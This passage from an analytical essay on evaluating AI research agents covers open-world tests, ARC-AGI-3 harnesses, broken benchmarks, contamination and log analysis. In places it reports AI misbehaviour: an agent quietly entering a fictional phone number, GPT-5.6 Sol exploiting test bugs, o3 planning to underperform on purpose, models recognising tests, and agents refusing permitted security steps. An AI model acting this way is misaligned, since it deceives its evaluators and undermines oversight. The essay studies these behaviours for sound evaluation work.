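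Nobody has a list of all the tasks that make up open-ended research, so an evaluator cannot sample them at random. Every test set consists of tasks that somebody thought of, found or could afford. If their way of finding tasks misses a certain kind, a bigger set collected the same way will miss it too, just as adding familiar items could not distinguish systems P and Q.

The omissions also tend to be systematic. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that benchmarks favour tasks that designers can specify precisely, grade automatically and run quickly on a low budget. Such tasks leave out some of the work that the draft account lists. For example, if the task description states the hypothesis, the agent doesn't have to choose one. Designers also usually check that every problem has an answer, so giving up is never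 the right decision.

The evaluator therefore has to argue that the tasks cover the capability. One approach is to narrow the claim to work that can be listed. For example, a laboratory could list every project it started last year, including those it dropped, and draw 30 at random. The success rate would apply, within sampling error, to that laboratory's projects, but extending it to another laboratory would require an argument about what the two have in common. Without a list, the evaluator can compare the candidate tasks with the components in the draft and check that each component decides the outcome of several tasks. The written case should also name the kinds of work that the tasks omit. These steps will not reveal a component missing from the draft, so people who have not seen the draft should supply some of the tasks.

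It makes sense to begin with a few open-ended tasks and read closely what the agent does, mainly to find components missing from the draft. Small experiments can then change one suspected component at a time. A larger set of tasks is worthwhile only once the evaluator has some evidence about which differences between tasks matter.

### Open-world evaluations

An *open-world evaluation* is a small number of long, realistic tasks that evaluators assess by close reading of what the system did. Kapoor and colleagues give five dimensions for recognising one:

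- Openness: the agent deals with live users, services or platforms instead of a sealed test environment.
- Complexity and duration: the task would take a person days or weeks and has many interdependent steps.
- Number of tasks: there is one task, or few enough that people can inspect each closely.
- Human intervention: people may step in when the agent meets an obstacle that has nothing to do with the capability under test.
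- Method of evaluation: the evaluators rely mainly on the logs of the agent's behaviour, and much less on a single score across many runs.

No single dimension decides whether a project counts. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on an experiment in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run. The agents worked in a sealed environment, but Kapoor and colleagues still count the experiment because it was a single long task with human help and a qualitative assessment. They are more hesitant about Anthropic's use of agents to find security flaws in the Firefox browser. That work happened in a real setting, but its main purpose was to fix the flaws, and they count such projects only if someone systematically and publicly documents what the agent did.

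### The App Store experiment

For their first study, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They kept the app simple to test the rest of the process, which includes signing certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's review. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, software that lets a model operate a computer over long periods. It had a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. The main criterion was whether the app appeared in the store. The evaluators also counted their interventions and separated the unavoidable ones from those that reflected a limitation of the agent.

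They told the agent that this was a test. They reasoned that if a model behaves differently when observed, this mainly undermines tests of its intentions, while success at a task demonstrates the ability whether or not the model knows it is being observed. That is right about success, but a failure would have been harder to interpret, since an agent that knows it is being tested might fail on purpose.

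After two dry runs, the agent took about 45 minutes in the main run to build a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, complete the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and the agent spent the rest checking whether Apple had reached a decision.

The evaluators intervened five times. Apple's rules or a software crash made four of these interventions unavoidable. The fifth came when the agent could not find login credentials it had received earlier. It asked for help, then found a key in the expected place and carried on.

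The logs showed behavior that could not be seen in the final result. On Apple's form, the agent entered a phone number reserved for use in fiction, although it had asked for help with the credentials. The evaluators noticed this only when they reviewed the run later. While waiting for Apple, the agent began, without prompting, to delegate its status checks to subagents and keep shorter memory files, and its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. Publication was a weak test of quality, because Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing and a screenshot on its store page had visible formatting errors.

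### What one run can reveal about structure

The run showed that the task also requires keeping track, over many days, of what one has already received and decided, and judging when to ask for information instead of making it up. An account of the task based on Apple's list of steps would probably have omitted both. The run was also evidence against an expected bottleneck, graphical interfaces. These have often stopped such agents, but when a command hung waiting for someone to click a button, this agent took a screenshot and simulated the click.

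Kapoor and colleagues classify the lost credentials as a failure of memory management rather than a gap in capability, because the agent could log in once it had found the key. That is fair if the claim is that the agent can handle authentication, since the lapse is then incidental. But if the claim is that it can see a project through ten days of work, memory is part of the capability, and the evaluators supplied a missing component when they helped. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge making a similar judgement call when they blamed the crash on the infrastructure.

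One success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 5%. A single run also can't show how the components combine, because nothing varied. It leaves untested any step that never came up. Here, Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so nobody learned how the agent would respond to a rejection. Comparing agents on one run each is also unreliable. If two agents each succeed half the time, one will succeed and the other fail in half of all such comparisons, and a tester may mistake this for a real difference between them.

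Kapoor and colleagues accept that these studies cannot cleanly rank models. They value the studies for showing the upper bound of what agents can do, though in Barnett and Thiergart's terms a success establishes only a lower bound. They also acknowledge that other groups cannot repeat a run exactly, and that information on the internet grows, so the same task a year later is a different test. Specialists have to judge the output, and they may miss things in logs that can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). When people help the agent, it is harder to tell how much of the result to credit to the agent.

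Their six recommendations address some of these problems. Evaluators should state which capability they are measuring and what success would mean. They should also record when, why and how people intervened, analyse and publish the logs, monitor the run as it happens, do dry runs first, and report the cost. The C compiler shows why defining the capability should come first. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics saw a product well below what a competent compiler engineer would deliver, and Anthropic had not said clearly which of the two it was measuring. Public logs let outsiders check the evaluators' interpretation of a run, but the sample is still a single run.

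Evaluators can roughly judge when to stop exploring. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published an estimate, which he credited to Alan Turing, of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. If evaluators have recorded 40 failures and 8 of them are each the only one of their kind, the next failure has about a 20% chance of being a new kind, and more exploration would probably be worthwhile. The estimate assumes that future tasks come from the same source as past ones, so it doesn't cover kinds of task that nobody has tried.

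### Varying one component at a time

Suppose the evaluators suspect that memory limits the agent's success on long projects. As with agent R and its dead ends, they can supply the suspected component and see how much success rises. They would run the same project with and without giving the agent a list of its credentials and past decisions at the start of every session.

Such an experiment needs about 39 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 50% to 80% at the usual 5% significance level. At $1,000 a run, the 78 runs would cost $78,000 and put 78 apps into Apple's review queue. If a simulated review replaced the ten-day wait, each run might cost about $25 and the experiment about $2,000. But a simulated reviewer raises only the objections its designer thought of, and removing the wait may remove what strains the agent's memory.

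Changing one component at a time can also hide the effect of components that substitute for each other. Suppose an agent can recover a lost credential either from its own notes or by searching the disk. Removing only the notes or blocking only the search makes no difference, so an evaluator might conclude that neither matters. But with both unavailable, the agent fails. When two components might substitute for each other, the evaluator should test the agent with both components, with each one alone, and with neither.

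The larger set can then include pairs of tasks that differ only in one component that mattered in these experiments, and tasks that need several such components at once. Tasks that first suggested a component shouldn't count as evidence for it, because the evaluator chose the explanation to fit them. The tasks in the larger set also have to be unfamiliar to the systems being tested if the claim is about handling new problems.

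### Novelty by design in ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks and competitions, released ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. The main requirement was that the tasks be unfamiliar. Its 135 "environments" are small turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells. A player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and gets no instructions or stated goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical paper, lists four components of the capability: exploring, working out the rules, identifying a goal, and planning and carrying out a route to it.

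An in-house studio designed the games, which could draw only on basic knowledge, such as that objects persist or that things fall. They could not use letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". Each game had to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. To compare two games in the set, the team asked whether one program could solve both and still be at least 50% shorter than their separate solutions joined together. For example, if the separate solutions were 200 lines each, a joint program of 200 lines or fewer would mark the pair as too similar. This check measures how much the games differ from each other, but not how much they resemble material that a model has practised on. The team also ran automated random play to catch levels that a player could beat by luck.

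For the human check, about ten members of the public tried each game once at a test centre in San Francisco. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. It describes the result as humans solving 100% of the environments, but this is the share of games that met the rule, not the share a typical player would solve. In the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) were complete solutions, according to counts in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. A game that only one person in ten could solve would have about a 26% chance of passing the two-in-ten rule. The forum post *momom2's Shortform* calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers tuned their measure to get it. That is too harsh, since the rule does show that people without special training can solve each game, but the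 two percentages are not on the same scale.

An AI system's score depends on whether it finishes and how many actions it takes. For each level the system completes, the scorers take the median number of actions among people who completed that level, divide it by the system's number of actions, and square the result. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human median gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count more. A low score can mean that a system did not finish or that it took many more actions than people did.

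### Eight months of scores

The foundation tests commercial models on the 55 "semi-private" games, and the best results on these games rose very quickly. The figures below come from *ARC-AGI-3* and from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and *Results*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Test conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official setup | 0.50% |
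| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official setup | 7.78% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official setup | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Not stated | 99.09% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | Not stated | 100.00% |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter uses the developer's own methods for managing a long interaction. The November figures probably come from the Provider Adapter, because the same list gives GPT-6 a score of 99.95%. But even on ARC Prize's Standard harness, the best score rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months.

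Part of the rise may reflect practice on similar games. Although the test games stayed private, their format became public, so a developer can have a model invent similar games, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this happened, intentionally or not, with the two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks, which used static grid puzzles. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the puzzles' numerical colour code although the prompt had not mentioned it.

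The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports some evidence on how general the July gain was. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private set of interactive puzzle games. It improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but by far less than on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on similar games. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game could be an isolated setback, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite its much lower total. Kamradt is right that one game is weak evidence. The smaller gain across all of Witness is better evidence that some of the improvement was specific to ARC-AGI-3, though differences in difficulty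 and scoring between the two benchmarks could account for some of the gap.

Tasks also stay new to some systems after they become easy for others. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% and 81.7% on the two earlier ARC benchmarks but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Either ARC-AGI-3's interactive games require something that the earlier static puzzles do not, or Thinking Machines had not trained the model for that format.

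The designers had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even when the systems succeeded. But with the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a model that works out the rules then plays about as efficiently as a person. This suggests that working out the rules, rather than planning, was the bottleneck.

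Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a system can do research. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has general human-level intelligence. Every game can also be won, so the benchmark never requires a system to recognise that a project should end without a result.

### What the two harnesses measure

The Standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after every action, so the model carries forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter keeps that reasoning and summarises the history when it gets long. OpenAI had argued for this arrangement in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% after OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and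 summarising. OpenAI reported scores only for both settings together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed or whether one could substitute for the other. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize answered that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

ARC Prize had good reason to distrust special harnesses. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three games, then tested those harnesses on other games. On a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The Duke harness apparently contained human insight that helped with only some games. By contrast, the Provider Adapter consists of general features for long conversations.

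If memory is part of the construct, the Provider Adapter makes the test easier by supplying part of what the test should measure. If it isn't, the adapter makes the test fairer, because the Standard harness lowers scores for an irrelevant reason. The foundation has not been consistent about whether memory is included. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists it among the abilities that the new benchmark would require, but the four components in *ARC-AGI-3* do not include it.

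GPT-6 Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort suggest that memory matters a great deal here. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level. With the Standard harness, it scored 62.7% at maximum effort, 17.5% at low effort and 35.2% with reasoning turned off. It may have scored higher with reasoning off than at low effort because a model without private reasoning works through the problem in the visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at low effort it reasons privately and then loses the result. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but an evaluator could do so by asking the model at low effort to copy its reasoning into its notes.

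TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that news reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% although the two models had used different harnesses. On the common interface, the newer model gained about 55 percentage points, and the other 37 came from changing the harness. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result with labels. The setup that a product uses is better for predicting how the product will perform, while the common interface is better for comparing how models manage with the same limited tools.

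### Ways to keep tasks unfamiliar

A *private set* keeps the individual tasks secret. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that reach developers' servers during testing, and 55 fully private ones that the foundation reserves for its competition and a few partners. The foundation gave the private games different mechanics so that practice on the public ones would help less. This is expensive. If each of the 486 people who tested the candidate games attended one session, at $115 to $140 each, their fees would total about $56,000 to $68,000, before bonuses and the designers' pay. Outsiders also can't inspect the private games for faults. Judging by the 2026 scores, a kind of task may soon become familiar even if the individual tasks stay secret.

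*Unpublished questions* come closer to real research. Shadow evaluations use a research group's current projects, which have no published answers that a model could have learned. But once the group publishes, the question is no longer new to later models. Specialists must supply the questions and spend time grading the work, so the sample will be small and will reflect what those groups were studying. An unpublished question can still be routine if its answer follows easily from earlier papers.

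*Generated variants* are much easier to produce. A program changes the names, numbers, layout or rules of a task and can make as many versions as the evaluator wants. The variants suit experiments on one component, because the program can hold everything else constant. But the program also limits their diversity. If it combines ten rules two at a time, there are 45 possible pairs, so 10,000 variants contain at most 45 structures. A developer who builds a similar program can train a model on all 45.

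An evaluator could use generated variants to study components, a private set to compare models repeatedly, and a few unpublished projects to check the broader claim. For each set, it helps to record when the format became public and which models were trained after that date. The most informative result may be a model's first score on a format that did not exist during its training. ARC-AGI-3 came close to providing such a result in March 2026, although three preview games had been public since the previous July. ARC Prize will need to invent another format to get such a result again.

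## Ruling out other explanations of a score

Even a model's first score on an unfamiliar format can have causes other than its capability, such as a wrong answer key or a missing tool. Before reading a score as a measure of the capability, the evaluator should check at least seven rival explanations, in roughly this order:

| Rival explanation | Sign in the data | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty items or graders | No system passes an item, or stronger systems fail it more often than weaker ones | Specialists recheck a random sample of passes as well as failures |
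| Contamination (the answers were in the training data) | The system solves items that don't give enough information to solve them | Use problems that nobody had solved when training ended |
| Cheating on the scoring rule | The system succeeds in suspiciously few steps | Read the successful runs, fix the flaw and rerun |
| Too small a budget | Many runs end at the limit | Raise the limit several-fold on some of the tasks |
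| An unsuitable harness | The same tool errors recur across tasks | Repair the tools or change the harness, then rerun |
| Refusals | The agent declines a step or stops early without a reason | Count refusals separately, and test a version that refuses less if the developer has one |
| Recognition that a test is under way | The model's reasoning mentions an evaluation | Compare matched tasks that look more and less like a test |

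This section starts with faulty items and graders because every later check relies on accurate marking. Contamination and cheating make scores too high, while small budgets, unsuitable harnesses and refusals make them too low. Test recognition, where a model detects that it is being tested, comes last because it is the hardest to rule out and can also distort the reruns that the other checks depend on.

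### Faulty items and graders

SWE-bench takes its problems from bug reports in open-source software. A model writes a fix without seeing the tests that will grade it. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description didn't mention, such as the name of a function. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out, and 5.1% had other flaws.

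OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, where flaws are most likely, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It found flaws in 82 problems, which means at least 16.4% of the 500 are flawed, and the share among the 362 it didn't examine is unknown. The best model at the time scored 80.9%, so it failed 19.1% of the problems, not much more than the share already known to be flawed.

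OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of longer tasks, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and that reviewers examined only those. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In another, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and 249 were found to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

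Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks, so the estimate is too low if the filter missed any broken ones. If OpenAI had reviewed a random sample of 60 of these tasks and found none broken, it could have been about 95% confident that no more than 5% of the 445, or 22 tasks, were broken.

The best model passed 80.3% of the public tasks, but the engineers had found only 65.9% of them to be free of faults. At least 14 percentage points of that score therefore came from tasks that the engineers considered broken. The engineers named tests that let incomplete fixes pass as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Even if the model passed all of those tasks, about 5 points would remain unexplained. The model may have earned them by guessing unstated requirements or already knowing the solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing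 firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied existing solutions.

FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, had a similar share of faulty items. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 revision that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. After auditing the whole benchmark, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* says that an AI-assisted review first flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and a human review followed.

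This was far more than Epoch had expected. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) had reported that second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about one problem in 20. Epoch has added problems since then, which may account for some of the difference. But reviewers can also overlook errors, even in a randomly chosen sample. In 2024, no model could solve more than 2% of FrontierMath, so a problem with a wrong answer in the key looked the same as a hard one. Errors are easier to notice once capable systems keep giving an answer that disagrees with the key. Evaluators testing a capability that no system yet has can't rely on this, so they should ask a second specialist to solve a sample of items without seeing the answers.

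Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models' scores rose after the correction but that their ranking stayed similar. Claims comparing models on the old version therefore mostly still hold, but claims about how often a model solves such problems do not.

Audits that look only at failures can introduce their own bias. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, checked all 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a simulation of airline customer service, and found errors in 25. They measured the share of tasks that an agent would complete in all five attempts. Without the faulty tasks, the average over 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of 1.6% on the faulty ones. But they looked only for good work that the benchmark had marked as a failure, so they could not find bad work that had passed. Running an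 agent that does nothing is an easy way to check for bad work that passes. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a study in which do-nothing agents passed 38% of airline booking tasks.

### Contamination

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. It then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the set. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some tasks. This is good evidence that the models had seen those problems in training, but it doesn't show how many points the exposure added to their scores.

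Testers can rule out the possibility that a model learned the solutions in training by using problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* consists of 68 mathematical conjectures with no known proof as of August 2026, so a model whose training ended before then cannot have learned one. For later models, testers can drop any conjectures that have since been resolved, though this will shrink the set. Each attempt has a budget of $300, so a failure is weak evidence of what a model could do with $3,000.

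### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes half the time. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids as cheating. It detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in its usual harness, and the estimated time horizon depended heavily on how it treated those attempts.

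| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Assumption about honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | All would have failed |
| Discard | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | They would have gone like other attempts at similar tasks |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported | All would have succeeded |

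If METR detected all the cheating, the lowest and highest figures bracket what the model would have scored by honest work, apart from sampling error, because the success rate of honest attempts at those tasks must lie between 0 and 100%. Any cheating that METR missed would count as success and make even the lowest figure too high. Discarding the cheating attempts may bias the estimate, since a model may be most likely to cheat on tasks that it cannot otherwise do. It also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR (2026) had reported in January that only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. With the cheating attempts discarded, the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

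METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions in response. A better estimate would require repairing the flawed tasks and rerunning them. Clearer instructions might also help, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

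### When an unexpected route counts as success

METR's tasks came with constraints, so METR could define cheating as breaking them. An evaluator who has only a draft description of the capability will see models succeed in ways that no rule covers. Some of these ways bypass the capability, while others are forms of it that were left out of the draft.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful standard called *protocol validity*. A test's protocol includes everything the agent can see, change and use, and the scoring rule. The score supports a claim about a capability only if the protocol makes that capability necessary for success. A score is invalid when the protocol exposes a shortcut, the agent uses it, and the grader credits the result as if the agent had used the intended capability. An agent that opens a file it shouldn't have, but doesn't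 use it, has not inflated its score. A faulty grader can also inflate the score of an agent that did nothing unusual.

They applied this standard to 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks, using a language model as the judge. On Frontier Science, a benchmark from OpenAI, the judge found an invalid score in 331 of 494 successful runs, or 67%. In most of these, the agent had found the paper the question was based on and copied its solution. On another benchmark, AutoLab, the figure was 24 of 36. The other benchmarks had rates of 21.7% or lower, but five of the samples contained only runs already flagged as suspicious, so their rates are weak evidence about those benchmarks as a whole. Five benchmarks had no invalid scores, and four of those are internal suites that outsiders can't easily check.

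Frontier Science shows why the standard is hard to apply to research. Shao and colleagues treat independent derivation as the intended capability, so copying from the paper counts as a shortcut. But a researcher who finds that a question has already been answered has done part of the job well, and would waste months deriving the answer again. Whether the 331 runs succeeded depends on whether "research" means getting a correct answer or producing one that nobody has published. The logs can't show which meaning is right, because both fit the same behaviour.

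Two checks can still resolve many cases. The first is whether the route to the answer would exist outside the test, as published papers would. A success that depends on the test's stored answers is no reason to expect success elsewhere, because those answers would not be available there. The second check is to remove the route and run the task again. Shao and colleagues call the resulting drop in score the *Mislead gap*. They report a gap of 0.447 on a subset of Frontier Science, where runs that closely matched the source averaged 0.850 and the others 0.403. This figure appears to compare runs that used the paper with runs that did not. If so, the groups may have differed in other ways, and rerunning the same tasks without the paper would give stronger evidence.

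Some people object that any success should count, and that evaluators shouldn't dictate how an agent succeeds. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark exists to predict what the agent will do elsewhere, so it matters whether the success would survive a small change in the task or harness. This answers the objection when the agent's route to success is fragile. When the route survives every change the evaluator tries, the objection seems right, and the draft account should probably include that route.

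Other cases remain a matter of judgement. Suppose an agent has to find out why a training run keeps failing, and it tries 500 settings until one works. When the evaluator allows only ten trials, the agent's success rate drops from 80% to 15%. This shows that the agent depends on running many trials, but it doesn't settle whether its approach counts as research. Chemists also screen thousands of compounds, and their work is accepted as research. The safest course is to report both rates and limit the claim to problems where the agent can run many trials. The written account should specify the allowed resources and strategies before any results come in, as it does the evidence for and against each component.

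### What run logs can show

Failures caused by small budgets, unsuitable harnesses or refusals look the same in the results as failures caused by a lack of ability. To tell them apart, evaluators read the logs, which record what the agent received, wrote and did. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) recommends reading some runs in full and choosing others for what they might reveal, such as runs that stopped near a limit, successes that took very few steps, and cases in which an agent solved a hard task but failed an easier one.

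In one example, an agent scored unexpectedly low on a cybersecurity test of 40 challenges, each run ten times. In several low-scoring runs, the agent had refused important steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" found a few of these refusals but missed others, because different models refuse in different words. Counting all of these runs as evidence that the model lacked the ability would have understated what it could do.

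Kirgis and colleagues collected similar cases from other evaluations. In some, tool-use errors accompanied more than half of the failures, and in one, installing missing software packages raised a cybersecurity score by 10%. In another set of cybersecurity tests, each tenfold increase in the token budget, up to 50 million tokens, improved performance by about the same amount. A model could therefore score higher in these tests with a larger budget, just as a model could score higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness.

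An error in the log of a failed run did not necessarily cause the failure. Suppose 100 runs succeed and 100 fail, with tool errors in 60 of the failures. If tool errors also occur in 50 of the successes, the success rate is 45% with an error and 56% without, so the errors explain little. If they occur in only 10 of the successes, the rates are 14% and 69%. Even then, harder tasks might cause both the errors and the failures. To check, the evaluator should repair the tool and rerun the failed tasks. If the agent still goes wrong at the same point with working tools and enough budget, it probably lacks something the task requires.

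Reading the logs can also reveal a component that the score leaves out. In 13 of the sound τ-Bench tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something that airline policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. The two models resemble systems P and Q because their similar totals hid a difference in resistance to persuasion.

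### What log reading misses

An experiment can look convincing in its log even when the result is wrong. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of 100 research tasks, therefore gives its AI judge the agent's working environment and tells it to rerun calculations that take little compute when it can't settle a suspicious claim by reading. Some of the transcripts are also longer than 4 million characters, and a model that is simply asked to criticise one tends to focus on whatever stands out near the end. The study therefore makes its judge go through the stages of the work one by one and cite line numbers, files or exact values for its claims.

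AI readers also make mistakes that only people have caught so far. On τ-Bench, GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 12 sound ones. In 53 human-labelled Frontier Science runs, the judge used by Shao and colleagues missed 9 of the 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged only two runs, so its count of 331 may be too low. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one behaviour in a log is much easier than doing the task, so AI readers are worth using even when the agents are unreliable. That is plausible, but evaluators still need to check the readers against human labels on runs that weren't used to write the readers' instructions.

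Caban examined 55 papers on agent evaluation, chosen to cover known problems rather than at random, and found that 26 did not report a chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. He also warns that graders can agree perfectly about a conversation in which the simulated customer behaves unlike real ones.

Logs help least with detecting whether a model recognised a test, because they contain only the thoughts that the model writes down. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and Kirgis and colleagues cite an evaluation in which o3 planned to answer physics questions wrongly because it expected a penalty for doing too well. Dubois and colleagues mention a test whose error messages revealed that it was an evaluation, which researchers discovered only later. But a log without such remarks may come from a model that noticed nothing or from one that left its suspicions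 out of its written reasoning. METR says that it could become more worried if future models showed much less visible misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It considers it impossible to check for this in an ordinary test before release, because the check would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

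## Inferring structure from patterns of scores

Once an evaluator has ruled out the worst errors in the scores, comparing many systems on many tests can suggest which tests draw on the same ability. Psychologists have reasoned this way since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on very different ones, and proposed that a single general intelligence explains this. Their main tool, *factor analysis*, doesn't require an agreed account of the capability, but it does require scores from at least dozens of systems.

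### How factor analysis works

The analyst starts with a table that has a row for each system and a column for each test, and rescales every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The method treats each score as a weighted sum of a few *common factors*, which influence several tests, plus a *unique part*, which influences only one:

score on a test = (loading 1 × system's level on factor 1) + (loading 2 × system's level on factor 2) + … + unique part

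A *loading* is the weight of one factor in one test. If there is only one factor, the loading equals the correlation between the test and the factor, so a loading of 0.9 means that the factor accounts for 0.9², or 81%, of the variance in that test's scores. The other 19% is unique variance, which includes random noise and any real skill that no other test in the table requires, and the analysis can't separate the two.

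Nobody can observe the factors, so the analyst infers the loadings from the correlations between tests. With one factor, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. Suppose tests 1 and 2 correlate 0.72, tests 1 and 3 correlate 0.63, and tests 2 and 3 correlate 0.56. The square of test 1's loading is then 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so its loading is 0.9. The same method gives loadings of 0.8 for test 2 and 0.7 for test 3. Three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations, so this fit is no evidence for a single factor. With twelve tests, however, twelve loadings have to reproduce 66 correlations, and if they can't, the analyst needs more factors.

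With two or more factors, many sets of loadings fit the correlations equally well. The analyst can "rotate" the factors, which means redefining them as mixtures of one another, and usually chooses a rotation in which each test loads mainly on one factor. An *oblique* rotation allows the factors to correlate. The analyst also chooses the factors' names, such as "reasoning", by judging what the tests with high loadings have in common.

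Analysts decide how many factors to keep by looking at *eigenvalues*, which give the amount of variance along each dimension of the table in units of one test's variance. With twelve tests the eigenvalues add up to 12, so an eigenvalue of 6 would mean that one dimension accounts for half the variance. Kaiser's rule is to keep every dimension with an eigenvalue above 1. But unrelated tests correlate slightly by chance in any finite sample, so even pure noise produces some eigenvalues above 1. John Horn proposed *parallel analysis* in 1965 to account for this. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers of the same size as the original, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds the corresponding one in a set share of the random tables, typically 95%.

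Some studies use principal component analysis instead, which summarises all the variance, including the parts unique to each test. Its percentages therefore aren't directly comparable with shares of common variance from factor analysis.

### Convergent and discriminant evidence

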